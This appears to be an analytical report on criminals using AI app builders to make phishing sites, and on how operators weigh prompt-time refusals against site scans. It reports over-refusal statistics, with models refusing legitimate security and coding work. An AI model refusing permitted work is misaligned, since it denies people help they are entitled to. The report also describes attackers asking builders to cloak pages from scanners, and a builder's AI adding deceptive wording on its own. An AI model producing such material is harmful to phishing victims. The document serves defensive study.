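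Searching for related pages can also uncover sites before anyone reports them. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that starts from one phishing address and writes rules to find the rest of the campaign. It found 77,391 addresses that were missing from the researchers' original data, and at least one security engine later flagged 80.5% of them as malicious.

Criminals can respond by changing the design or moving to a different service. Saha Roy and colleagues point out that switching from one free builder to another costs nothing. The first builder would then record a successful takedown, while victims' losses continued on a domain it doesn't scan.

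Preparing sites in bulk makes the timing harder to judge. Akamai also found that criminals leave look-alike domains dormant for weeks or months to build up a clean reputation. On an app builder, a criminal could similarly publish a harmless page early and replace it with the phishing page just before sending the messages. The early publication would give the app builder's operator no extra time to catch the phishing page, because the delay that matters starts when that page goes live.

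## Legitimate users blocked by mistake

Scanning sooner and acting on weaker evidence both cut short more phishing campaigns, but they also stop more honest customers. The people most at risk do legitimate work that looks like phishing:

- developers who need a login page for a new service
- design agencies that rebuild a client's sign-in page, with the client's real logo, from an account with no visible link to the client
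- teachers who want a fake parcel notice to show a class
- security staff who send colleagues a simulated phishing page, with their employer's permission, to see who types in a password.

The teachers and security staff want a convincing imitation, which is harmless only because it is authorized. Saha Roy and colleagues found that phishing and legitimate pages made with the same builder can share most of their code, so ordinary pages can also be mistaken for phishing.

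### What each mistake costs

A mistaken refusal delays the user by a few minutes if rewording the request works. If it doesn't, the operator may lose a customer. Joseph Perla, the founder of an AI routing company, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards intervened so often.

Mistaken blocks do more harm when an AI agent is working alone, because nobody is there to reword the request. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 with safeguards switched on and, in one computer-use test, gave the model a zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. An app builder's agent might similarly abandon a long build because of one refused step.

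After a wrongful takedown, customers can't sign in or pay, and links in the owner's emails and adverts stop working. If the operator also locks the database, the owner loses access to orders and customer records until someone there reviews the case.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that users start 100,000 new projects, 0.5% of them are malicious, and a check catches 90% of the malicious ones. The result depends mainly on how often the check flags a legitimate project.

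| | Flags 1% of legitimate projects | Flags 0.1% of legitimate projects |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious projects flagged | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Legitimate projects flagged | 995 of 99,500 | About 100 of 99,500 |
| Precision | 31% | 82% |

At the 1% error rate, the check stops more than two legitimate projects for each malicious one. Catching all 500 malicious projects would raise precision only to 33%. To reach 95% precision at the original catch rate, the check could flag only about 24 of the 99,500 legitimate projects, an error rate of 0.024%.

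The result is also sensitive to the base rate, which an operator may not know. If only 0.1% of projects were malicious, the check with the 0.1% error rate would have a precision of 47%.

### Checking every prompt

These figures assume one check per project. If an operator checks every prompt, an honest user has many chances to run into a mistake. For an error rate p and n independent prompts, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal is:

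1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate prompts, a legitimate project with 30 prompts has about a 3% chance of being interrupted. In the example above, the check would interrupt about 2,900 legitimate projects instead of 100. If it still caught 450 malicious projects, precision would fall from 82% to 13%. To interrupt only 0.1% of legitimate projects over 30 prompts, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 30,000 legitimate prompts.

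One mistaken block can make others more likely. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that after Anthropic's safeguards flagged something in a Claude Code conversation, they could block even a simple follow-up message, and researchers had to restart the session.

This clustering concentrates the same number of refusals on fewer people. If each affected project received ten refusals rather than one, the check would interrupt about 0.3% of legitimate projects instead of 3%. But those projects would be nearly unusable, and an agency that builds sign-in pages for banks might have the same trouble with every client.

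### How often AI models refuse legitimate work

Current models almost never refuse ordinary programming tasks. *SkillShield* (2026) tested a new set of security instructions for coding agents and five existing defences on 731 harmless tasks from a software engineering benchmark. It used six models and counted only refusals on safety grounds. The models refused none of the tasks with the existing defences, and 32 of the 36 configurations with the new instructions had refusal rates of 0.68% or less.

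One configuration reached 16.3%, on the model Qwen3. Its rules came from records of past failures and described broad warning signs that can also appear in honest tasks. Rules that named specific command patterns produced a rate of 0.27%. An app builder's operator faces a similar choice between broad and specific rules when writing its own instructions. For example, "refuse any page with a bank's name and a password box" would be a very broad rule. The test covered only single requests, so it doesn't show how often a refusal would interrupt a whole project.

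Refusals are much more common in security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

The true rate of outright refusal was probably lower, because the researchers also counted vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. They identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

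The pattern behind the refusals may have lasted longer than the rates. Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" met refusals 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. Students who said that they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition, also did worse:

| Prompt | Refused |
|---|---|
| No statement of permission | 11.6% |
| Statement of permission | 21.8% |
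| Statement of permission and attack-related words | 50.0% |

Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they were asking for something sensitive, which would account for part of the difference. To isolate the effect of the statement itself, Campbell and colleagues reworded prompts to remove it, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. If so, a security tester who truthfully says that a phishing simulation is authorised could be refused more often than a criminal who asks for a plain login page.

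Some tests deliberately use prompts that sound worse than they are. *PurpCode* (2025) trained a model to write safer code and tested it on 750 harmless requests for code that could be mistaken for an attack, and on 589 prompts picked by hand from over 3,000 candidates. The model gave acceptable answers to more than 90% of the prompts in each set. In the hand-picked set, insecure code also counted as a failure, so the refusal rate may have been well below 10%. A real operator would see fewer borderline requests than these tests contain.

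### Classifiers on real traffic

A classifier that runs on every message needs a far lower error rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such classifier flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Some of the flagged traffic may have been real attacks, so the share of traffic flagged by mistake was at most 0.05%. If each exchange is independent, a rate of 0.05% would interrupt about 1.5% of 30-exchange conversations, and a rate of 0.38% would interrupt about 11%.

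The new system achieves this partly by working in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, which makes the decision, so the first stage can be wrong fairly often without annoying anyone. In one version, the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. An app builder could copy this arrangement, but it shouldn't expect the same error rate. These classifiers look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ever mention, while an app builder's classifiers would have to judge login pages, which are very common.

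An average can also hide a group of users who are constantly refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam benchmark but 26% of those in a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. An app builder could similarly have a tiny overall error rate but frequently refuse people working in online banking.

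Safeguards may intervene less often because the rules have changed as well as because accuracy has improved, as Anthropic's more recent safeguards against cyberattacks show. When it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) still go to a less capable model. Neither the 60% figure nor the earlier "less than 5% of sessions" is a rate of wrongful refusal, because both count correct interventions too.

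Complaints provide examples of mistaken blocks but don't show how often they happen. SC Media reported that Claude Code users filed more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about blocked harmless content, including material for a cybersecurity lab. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a refused request about new configuration options in Git, a tool programmers use to track code changes.

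The company a customer pays may be unable to fix a mistaken refusal if the refusal comes from another company's model. When a user of the coding tool Cursor complained in the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, someone replied that the error came from Anthropic and Cursor was only passing it on. The suggested workaround was to switch models. An app builder that uses another company's model could switch automatically if its contract and its own rules allow it.

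### Live sites blocked by mistake

In October 2025, Google Safe Browsing marked every site on immich.cloud as dangerous. The domain belonged to the team behind Immich, a free program that people run on their own servers to store photos. Rasmussen writes in *Google flags Immich sites as dangerous* (2025) that browsers then showed a full-page red warning, with only a small link to continue to the site.

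The pages that Google listed were previews of new versions of Immich itself, including their login pages. Rasmussen guesses that Google took them for imitations of the project's own demo site. It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous* points instead to a misconfigured security setting. Google wrote in its notice only that the pages tried to trick visitors into doing something dangerous, which didn't settle the matter.

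To appeal, the team had to open a Google account and request a review. Google cleared the domain a day or two later, then flagged it again as soon as the team created another preview. The team planned to move its previews to a separate domain, and It's FOSS later reported that the team had moved away from the .cloud addresses. Google acknowledges that it could mistake a safe site for a risky one.

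A few flagged previews made all of immich.cloud unavailable to most visitors. That domain belonged to one team, but on an app builder, unrelated customers have addresses on the same domain. In a similar case in 2014, Microsoft obtained a US court order to take over more than 20 domains of No-IP, which gives customers free web addresses. Microsoft was pursuing about 18,000 malicious addresses, but by No-IP's count, the seizure cut off about four million addresses belonging to 1.8 million customers.

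An app builder that misses phishing pages puts its honest customers at risk as well as the phishing victims, because an outside company may eventually block the domain that the sites share. The operator can limit the damage by keeping previews, free sites and paying customers' sites on separate domains. A custom domain also gives its owner some protection, but not if the block targets the server's IP address.

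### Warnings, holds and proof of identity

The mildest step an operator can take short of refusing a project is to warn the user. If a page has PayPal's name and a password box, for example, the builder could tell the user that publishing it will require proof of permission. That gives an honest agency time to get a letter from its client. But criminals also learn from the warning what to avoid, which is the usual argument for keeping checks hidden.

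In June 2026, Anthropic tried hidden safeguards on one category of requests to Fable 5. In posts that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But it called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users every intervention and to return a reason with each refused request from other companies' software.

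A hold keeps the project unpublished until a person has reviewed it. For a new site, this does far less harm than a takedown, since there are no customers to lose yet. But holds can make a detector look more accurate than it is. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a detector of malicious instructions aimed at AI agents. The detector could allow a message, block it or refer it to a person.

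| How to count a referral | Attacks caught | Legitimate messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As a block | 94.77% | 11.70% |
| As a pass | 0.80% | 1.51% |

The detector sent 68.5% of all test messages to a reviewer. Most of those messages were attacks, so the share would be lower on normal traffic. The difference between the two rates in the last column shows that about 10% of legitimate messages also went to a reviewer. If an app builder held 10% of the 99,500 legitimate projects in the earlier example for review, its staff would need more than 800 hours to clear them at five minutes each.

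Proof of identity can shorten the queue, although only a bank's own staff can use its email address as proof. A passport check shows who someone is, but not what they have permission to copy. It may still deter criminals, who would have to use a stolen identity or risk exposing their own.

Verified access goes further by relaxing the safeguards for people whose work requires it. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. Defense Access is open to both individuals and organisations. Individual applicants show a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie and should hear back within two days. Red Team Access covers authorised penetration testing and imitating real attackers, so it seems the closest fit for phishing simulations. Only organisations can apply for it, and they need evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted report of an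 earlier test. Anthropic aims to review these applications in two weeks, but reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

This gives a reviewer evidence to check, instead of relying on a claim that the model can't verify. Anthropic warns that the model may still refuse permitted work from approved users. The program isn't available on the free plan. A security firm also needs separate approval to do work for its clients.

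An app builder can't get blanket approval for its customers either, because Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model. Customers of some third-party platforms can apply themselves through a link the platform gets from Anthropic. Applying is far too much trouble for a teacher who needs one fake parcel notice, so a builder might do better to offer a ready-made training page that can't store what people type.

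### Appeals

Appeals work best at correcting mistakes when a person reviews the particular decision. Appeals against refused prompts are rarer than appeals against takedowns, probably because most people just try again. Anthropic accepts them from approved members of its verification program. According to a company email that Fintable (2026) reproduces, members can send in the details of a suspected false positive, and staff will review that block and use it to refine the safeguards.

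Appeals can mislead operators about their error rate, because many honest users will give up or move to a competitor without complaining, while some criminals will appeal because they have nothing to lose. Operators would get a better estimate of precision by having staff who don't know the original verdict review a random sample of flagged projects. To find out what share of legitimate projects the check stops, they would also need to know how many legitimate projects it examined.

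### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act gives some users a legal right to an explanation or an appeal. It applies to companies that serve users in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The Act's preamble lists web hosting as an example of a hosting service, so an app builder that publishes its users' sites almost certainly counts as a host for those sites.

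| Duty | What the company must do | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Notices (Article 16) | Let anyone report illegal content electronically, decide carefully and objectively, and tell the person who reported it the outcome | All hosts |
| Reasons (Article 17) | Tell the affected user what it restricted, the facts and rule behind the decision, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision | All hosts |
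| Complaints (Article 20) | Accept free complaints for at least six months after a decision, and not leave the outcome to automation alone | Online platforms, except small firms |
| Outside settlement (Article 21) | Engage with a certified dispute body, whose decisions are not binding | Online platforms, except small firms |

A firm is small if it has fewer than 50 staff and its annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €10 million. A small app builder still has to give reasons when it removes a site, but doesn't have to run a formal complaints system. A host of any size doesn't have to give reasons if it has no contact details for the user, or if the removed material was high-volume deceptive commercial content.

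It is less clear whether a large app builder has to follow the rules on complaints. The rules cover only online platforms, which the Act defines as hosts that distribute information to the public at a user's request. According to the preamble, web hosting doesn't count as distribution when it serves only as infrastructure for someone else's site. A builder that gives each customer a separate address looks a lot like infrastructure, but if it also promotes customers' apps in a public gallery, it looks more like a platform. Owners can go to court in either case, but getting a shop back online that way is slow.

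The duty to give reasons probably doesn't apply when an AI model refuses a prompt. Article 17 covers restrictions on information the user has provided, such as removing it, hiding it or closing the user's account. When a model declines to write a page, there is no page to remove. A user could argue that the refusal suspends the service "in part", which Article 17 also covers, but that reading is strained if the builder answers the next request as usual.

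The case for a duty to explain gets stronger as the project develops. If the operator blocks publication of a finished project it already stores, it is restricting the visibility of the user's work. If it suspends an account after repeated refusals, Article 17 clearly applies. Article 14 may even cover the refusal itself. It requires companies to describe their moderation tools, including automated ones, in their terms and to apply restrictions proportionately. A vague filter that the terms never mention would be hard to defend under Article 14, but that article doesn't entitle the user to an explanation of a particular refusal.

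Operators have a reason to prefer to refuse requests rather than take down sites, because they must explain a takedown in writing, while a refusal usually needs only an apology on the screen.

### Strict refusal or a later scan

The argument for strict refusal is that it stops abuse before anyone loses money and does little harm when it blocks a legitimate user by mistake. Anthropic used a version of this argument for Fable 5, which it released with deliberately cautious safeguards so that it could offer the model soon and safely. Fable 5.1 has more precise safeguards, but Anthropic chose to keep blocking some harmless uses to maintain a wider safety margin.

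A simple rule shows how far the argument goes. If a mistaken refusal costs C and a correct one prevents harm worth H, refusing is worthwhile when the probability that the project is malicious is greater than:

C / (C + H)

Suppose, again for illustration, that a mistaken refusal costs $5 and a phishing page costs its victims $1,000. The operator should refuse any project with more than about a 0.5% chance of being malicious. The earlier example assumed that same base rate, so the rule would lead to the absurd result of refusing practically any project.

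The $1,000 estimate is too high because a refused criminal can reword the request or try another builder. If only one in ten gives up, a correct refusal prevents $100 of harm on average, and the threshold rises to about 5%. If a later scan would have prevented 70% of that harm anyway, the threshold rises to about 14%. H stays high for dangerous help that people can't easily get elsewhere, so Anthropic's argument is stronger for advanced hacking than it would be for login pages.

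Under the same rule, operators should be much more cautious about takedowns. If a wrongful takedown costs a business $2,000 and a correct one saves victims $1,000, the operator should be at least 67% sure that a site is abusive before removing it. A scan can often provide that level of confidence because it checks the finished page.

Another argument for leniency at the prompt is that strict checks may most affect people who describe their work truthfully. Security staff and teachers tend to state their purpose, while criminals can leave theirs out. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can switch to models without safeguards, but defenders in ordinary companies usually can't.

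Leniency toward requests delays the decision to a stage where a mistake does more harm, so it works best when the builder scans sites at publication and holds suspicious ones instead of taking them down. It also depends on the site staying with the builder, since the operator can't scan a page if the user exports the code before publishing.

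## What operators and outside researchers have recorded

In August 2025, a month after Lovable introduced its prompt-time check and daily scan, Andriushchenko reported that the company's automated system was blocking about 1,000 unique projects a day and that its staff had taken down more than 300 sites in the previous two weeks.

At the end of March 2026, preview versions of Lovable's security features page, *Enterprise Grade Security for Everyone*, gave a larger figure of 10,000 malicious prompts prevented each day. A preview is a test version that a company may change or drop before release. Lovable's public security page in November 2026, *Secure by design*, has no count of abuse, so the 10,000 is best treated as a draft figure.

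Lovable's public page mentions automated systems that detect abuse "across users and workspaces", with staff reviewing high-risk activity. This may be the account-level protection Lovable was planning when it spoke to Proofpoint in 2025. Lovable doesn't say how many accounts it has stopped this way.

### Prompts, projects and sites

Lovable's three figures count different things. If a criminal asks for a fake bank page, is refused, and rewords the request nine times in the same project before giving up, Lovable could record ten blocked prompts or one blocked project, and no removed sites. If another criminal gets a page past the checks on the first attempt and publishes 20 copies, this adds nothing to the blocked prompts or projects but could later add 20 to the sites removed.

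The 10,000 prompts could therefore represent the same amount of abuse as the 1,000 projects, counted in a smaller unit, so the difference doesn't show that abuse grew or detection improved tenfold. Lovable's rules had also changed. The preview page mentions more than 20 of the company's own policies, up from more than a dozen in August 2025, so the later system may have blocked requests that the earlier one allowed.

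The two figures from August 2025 are just as hard to combine. At 1,000 projects a day, the automated system would have blocked about 14,000 in the two weeks when staff removed 300 sites. The share of abuse that Lovable stopped before publication could be well below the 98% these figures imply, because the 300 are only the sites that staff found and removed, and the 14,000 may include legitimate projects, repeat attempts by the same people and violations unrelated to phishing. If only 4,000 of the blocked projects were separate malicious ones, and another 700 malicious sites stayed online unnoticed, the true share would be 80%.

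### What a count of blocks leaves out

An outsider can't judge either number of blocks without knowing how many prompts or projects Lovable checked. A 2026 post written in the company's voice, which appears on the site Backlist as *We just crossed $500,000,000 ARR at Lovable but behind those numbers are*, gives a figure of 200,000 new projects a day. If each of the 10,000 blocked prompts had come from a different new project, the system would have interrupted 5% of new projects, or 0.5% if each affected project had ten blocked prompts. Lovable was much smaller in August 2025, so the post's figure can't be used with the 1,000 projects a day from that time.

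Even with the right total, the result would only be the share of projects that Lovable blocked. The share of malicious projects it caught also depends on how many got through. If all of the published 1,000 blocks a day were correct, the system could have caught 80% of malicious projects (if criminals started 1,250 a day) or 10% (if they started 10,000).

Lovable could estimate how many malicious sites its checks miss by having staff review a random sample of live sites that passed them. If 0.5% of those sites were malicious, a sample of 2,000 would contain about ten, though chance could easily make it anything from four to 17. At five minutes a site, the review would take about 167 hours. A company could do that a few times a year, and the result would be far more informative than a daily count of blocks.

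The Digital Services Act may lead to better figures. Article 15 requires hosts, other than small firms, to report publicly on their moderation at least once a year. The report must include the median time the host took to act on notices of illegal content, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools.

### Proofpoint's view from email

Proofpoint found far more abuse of Lovable than Lovable's own removal figure might suggest. From February 2025, it detected tens of thousands of Lovable addresses in email as threats each month. Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing* puts the number at "hundreds of thousands" a month, but the lower figure is safer to use because it comes from Proofpoint's own post.

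Lovable's staff removed 300 sites in two weeks, a rate of about 640 a month. That is only a few per cent of the number of addresses Proofpoint detected, but the share of sites removed could be higher. One site can have many addresses, since each page has its own and a criminal can add a different code to the link for each recipient, and Proofpoint doesn't explain how it counted them. The staff figure also leaves out any sites that Lovable removed automatically.

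A single discovery can also dominate a count of removals over a short period. Lovable removed a cluster of hundreds of domains after Proofpoint's report, but Proofpoint doesn't give the date. If the removal fell within Andriushchenko's two weeks, that cluster could account for most of his 300 sites, and the number would be a poor guide to a typical two weeks.

The campaigns that Proofpoint describes varied greatly in size and in what the Lovable page did.

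| Campaign | Messages | What the Lovable page did |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Microsoft sign-in, February 2025 | Hundreds of thousands | Showed a maths puzzle, then sent visitors to a phishing site elsewhere |
| UPS, June 2025 | Nearly 3,500 | Collected card details itself |
| Aave, a cryptocurrency service, June 2025 | Nearly 10,000 | Sent visitors to a fake Aave site that asked them to connect their wallets |
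| A German software company, July 2025 | Not published | Offered a fake invoice that installed malware |

The February campaign, which affected more than 5,000 organisations, sent over ten times as many messages as the UPS and Aave campaigns combined. A count of campaigns or sites would give it no more weight than either of the others. Of the three, only the UPS page collected the stolen information itself, so a count of pages with password or card forms would leave out the February campaign.

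Proofpoint's researchers also tested Lovable, using one or two prompts to make working phishing sites, including the server side, and a ClickFix page, which tricks visitors into running a harmful command on their own computers. Lovable's AI added its own deceptive wording to encourage visitors to interact with the page. Proofpoint expected the July changes to make this harder, but it doesn't report repeating the test afterward. Rerunning the same prompts would have been one of the simplest ways to measure the effect of the new prompt-time check.

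### Gen Digital's 140,000 sites

Rubín and colleagues at Gen Digital, whose products include Norton antivirus software, investigated 40 AI website builders and contacted 12 of them because they had found many malicious sites there. Between January and the end of August 2025, Gen blocked about 140,000 malicious sites that it classed as AI-generated, or roughly 580 new ones a day.

Gen and Lovable use "blocked" differently. Gen stops its customers from opening a page that is already online, while Lovable's automated system stops a project on its own platform. This is why Lovable alone could block 1,000 projects a day when Gen blocked 580 sites a day across many builders. Gen's count also leaves out malicious sites that none of its customers try to visit, unless the company finds them some other way.

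Most of the sites probably reached few Gen customers. The company says it protected nearly 190,000 people, which is about 1.4 for each site it blocked. A small number of sites may still have had many visitors, as in the 2020 study of phishing campaigns.

Nearly half of the sites imitated login pages, such as Microsoft's, Gmail's and Amazon's, and about a quarter targeted people who own or want to buy cryptocurrency. Some of Gen's examples were on Webflow and Squarespace, where people can also build sites without AI. Rubín and colleagues don't explain how they determined that AI had made a page, so the total may include some that people made by hand.

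In an article, an outside company thanks Lovable, Webflow and several other builders for quickly banning the sites it reported. This is useful evidence that these operators respond to complaints, but the article gives no response times or removal rates.

### Vercel after the Okta report

Public reports on v0 cover how easy the abuse was more than how much of it occurred. One of the fake sign-in pages that Bordjiba and De la Hoz reported in July 2025 impersonated a customer of Okta, the identity management company where they work. Such a page could take as little as 30 seconds to make, according to Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*. In a demonstration, Okta's researchers asked v0 to build a copy of Okta's login page and gave it the page's address.

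It was clear from that request that the page was a copy. A prompt-time check could have recognised the address of a well-known sign-in page and asked for proof of permission, without inferring anything from the user's other requests.

Vercel restricted access to the sites and began working with Okta on ways for outsiders to report abuse. Ty Sbano, Vercel's chief information security officer, told Axios that the company was investing in systems and partnerships "to catch abuse quickly", but his statement contained no figures. During the weeks it spent investigating one site, Okta saw criminals use v0 to make new sites imitating other technology companies. Okta had no evidence that anyone had entered credentials on the sites.

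The abuse was still going on ten months later. DeHarty (2026), in *Steal Smarter, Not Harder*, a report for the email security company Cofense, found that criminals were using Vercel's AI tool to make large numbers of realistic phishing sites. Signing up was easy, and the free plan included the basic AI features. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Spot Uptick in Use of Vercel for Phishing Campaigns* says Cofense warned of abuse "in growing numbers". Total abuse could have grown even if Vercel's checks had improved, as long as legitimate use grew even faster.

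### The phishing pages on Hugging Face

Some of the requests behind the 42 phishing pages Aikido found on Hugging Face are known, unlike those in the UPS case. According to *Reputation Radar #22*, DeepSite made 29 of the pages, and the criminals asked it to hide them from Google's and Bing's crawlers, two common download tools and headless browsers, which run without a visible window and are often used for automated scanning. Some also asked for the page to reject the first password a visitor entered, so that the victim would type it again.

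These requests gave a prompt-time check unusually strong evidence of abuse. Many honest owners keep a draft out of search results, but few have a reason to hide a login page from scanning tools, and fewer still want it to reject every password, even a correct one. The same instructions could have made a post-deployment scan less effective if the scanner used a headless browser, though the host could still have found them in the source code.

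All the pages were down by 29 October, 13 days after Aikido's report. Lovable promises to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours. The newsletter doesn't give a removal date for each page, so some may have come down within hours of the report. It also doesn't give the dates the pages went up, so their total time online is unknown.

The 42 pages were only a small part of the abuse on Hugging Face. JFrog, another security company, found 3,501 malicious Spaces (small web apps published there) that advertised cheats for computer games. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that the operation also used 1,559 GitHub code repositories, and that one installer carried a program that steals information from Windows computers. JFrog's count can't be added to Aikido's because it covers malware and there is no evidence that an AI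 builder made the pages, but it shows how much a total depends on what researchers look for.

The JFrog case also shows why it matters whether a host counts accounts or the items they publish. About 175 accounts had published the 3,501 Spaces, while the 1,559 GitHub repositories belonged to 1,557 accounts. Suspending one account would remove an average of 20 Spaces from Hugging Face, but usually only one repository from GitHub. If both companies reported the number of accounts suspended, GitHub would seem to have done nearly nine times as much work on the same operation.

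### Who publishes the figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Three of them recommend their own products in their reports: Gen recommends Norton 360, Okta its passwordless sign-in product, and Trend Micro, at the end of its study of fake CAPTCHA pages, its security tools. Aikido investigates abuse of one builder while selling $100 security tests to customers of another, Lovable. Guardio gave Lovable a very poor score in April 2025 and later became its supplier.

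Lovable has a commercial interest too. It published its enforcement figures alongside descriptions of its security features, in material meant to reassure customers. A builder benefits from reporting many blocks, just as a security company benefits from reporting a large threat, so neither has much reason to publish low figures.

This doesn't make the findings wrong, and other researchers can check some of them. Proofpoint published example addresses and the dates it first saw them, and Gen put a longer list on GitHub. But nobody outside Lovable can examine projects the company blocked before publication. Okta's statement that it had no evidence of stolen credentials is fairly credible, because a more alarming answer would have been better for its business.

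### Did abuse fall after July 2025?

The published figures are not enough to tell whether Lovable's new checks reduced abuse. Proofpoint gives a monthly range from February 2025 but no separate total for each month, and its article came out in August, too soon to show a lasting change. Gen's total ends on 31 August, so at least seven-eighths of the period it covers came before or during the month Lovable introduced the checks.

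In Trend Micro's rough timeline, the fake CAPTCHA campaigns became less common after April, then surged again in August. The quiet period began before Lovable introduced its checks and ended just after, the opposite of what one would expect if those checks had controlled the total number of campaigns. But Trend Micro didn't break the timeline down by host. Most of the pages it found were on Vercel, and the August increase could have happened entirely there.

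SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* reported that criminals were making more malicious sites despite Lovable's new protections. It cites campaigns documented by Proofpoint, most of which took place before July. Proofpoint first saw the page from the German malware campaign on 22 July, but Lovable hasn't given the day its checks began, so it is unclear whether that page had to pass them.

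Later evidence shows that some abuse continued, including the fake Bank of America and FedEx sites that Red Access found on Lovable in 2026. It doesn't show whether abuse increased or decreased, and several other changes make a comparison difficult.

**Growth in users.** Lovable's annual revenue rate rose from $100 million in July 2025 to $200 million in November and a reported $400 million in March 2026, according to Sacra, a company that researches private firms. If honest use also quadrupled over that period while the number of malicious sites doubled, the malicious share would have halved. The checks might then be working better even though more people were losing money. Revenue is only a rough guide to use, especially since criminals can work on the free plan.

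The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* counts 1,963,390 reported phishing attacks in the year to April 2025 and 4,251,720 in the year to April 2026. If a builder's phishing pages doubled over the same period, its share of the total would have stayed roughly the same. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, because the counts rely on feeds of suspicious addresses that other organisations collect.

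A security company that learns to recognise Lovable's fake CAPTCHA pages will find more of them, even if criminals publish no more than before. Proofpoint's article could have helped other companies find more by giving them examples to look for. Similarly, if Lovable made its filter stricter, it would block more projects even if users' requests stayed the same.

Paying customers can use their own domains for sites that Lovable hosts. If criminals switched to custom domains, a count of addresses ending in lovable.app would fall even though Lovable was still hosting the pages.

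The research firm Interisle found a possible example of abuse moving between older hosts. Domain Name Wire reported in *Report names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025) that phishing on free subdomains fell substantially because Google had reduced abuse of services such as Blogspot, but it rose on Webflow's and Vercel's domains. A year later, phishing on free hosting accounts was growing again. In *Phishing Landscape 2026*, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) attribute this to much heavier use of other providers, and they mention v0 as one of the attractions of such hosts. These totals are consistent with criminals moving from Google to its competitors, but new criminals could have produced the same pattern.

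Lovable made further changes after July 2025, including adding Guardio's scans and making projects private by default, so a drop in abuse in 2026 would be hard to attribute to the July checks. Separating the effect of refusing requests from that of scanning sites would be even harder, because Lovable introduced both in the same month. An operator could separate the two effects by starting the prompt-time check and the daily scan at different times, or by first testing each one on a random group of new accounts.

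Outside researchers could compare Lovable with similar builders that hadn't changed their checks. Suppose a security company finds 1,000 malicious pages a month on Lovable before July and 600 afterwards, while its count for the other builders rises from 1,000 to 1,300. Lovable's count has fallen by 40%. If it would otherwise have grown as fast as the others, it is 54% below the expected 1,300.

But if the 300 extra pages came from criminals who had left Lovable, the other builders are no longer a fair comparison, and the combined total fell by only 5%, from 2,000 to 1,900. The security company could look for such moves by checking whether pages on different builders sent stolen data to the same Telegram channel or linked to the same phishing site.

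## Using both checks together

TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack* reported that the prompt-time check and daily scan Lovable introduced in 2025 were meant "to make building phishing sites impossible". Two imperfect checks can't fully achieve that, but a simple calculation shows how close they might get.

Suppose the prompt-time check misses 30% of malicious projects and the scan, on its own, misses 40%. If their errors are independent, the scan also misses 40% of the malicious projects that the first check let through, so together they miss 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If the scan instead misses 70% of those projects, together they miss 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%.

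| Out of 1,000 malicious projects | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the prompt-time check | 300 | 300 |
| Of those, the scan catches | 180 | 90 |
| Get past both checks | 120 | 210 |

If the two checks' errors are correlated, the scan catches half as many additional projects as it would if the errors were independent, although its own miss rate is still 40%. It would have caught most of the 700 projects that the prompt-time check stopped, but those projects never become sites for it to inspect.

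An operator that tests its scan on a standard collection of phishing pages would get the 40% figure. If it reviewed live sites instead, it would get the 70% figure, because the prompt-time check has already removed many of the easy cases. The scan can therefore seem to get worse when an operator adds a prompt-time check, even if the scan hasn't changed.

The remaining harm is also greater than 12%, because victims can reach a page before the scan finds it. In the earlier 21-hour example, a daily scan with four hours of review prevented 29% of the harm from recognised pages. At that rate, about 25% of the harm would remain even if the errors were independent.

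### Why both checks miss the same projects

Some malicious projects are harder to recognise than others by any method. Suppose that half are crude and half are careful. The prompt-time check catches every crude project but misses 60% of the careful ones, while the scan misses 10% of the crude projects and 70% of the careful ones. Overall, the prompt-time check still misses 30% and the scan 40%. But only careful projects get past the first check, and the scan misses 70% of those, so together the checks miss 21% of all malicious projects, even though their errors are independent within each group.

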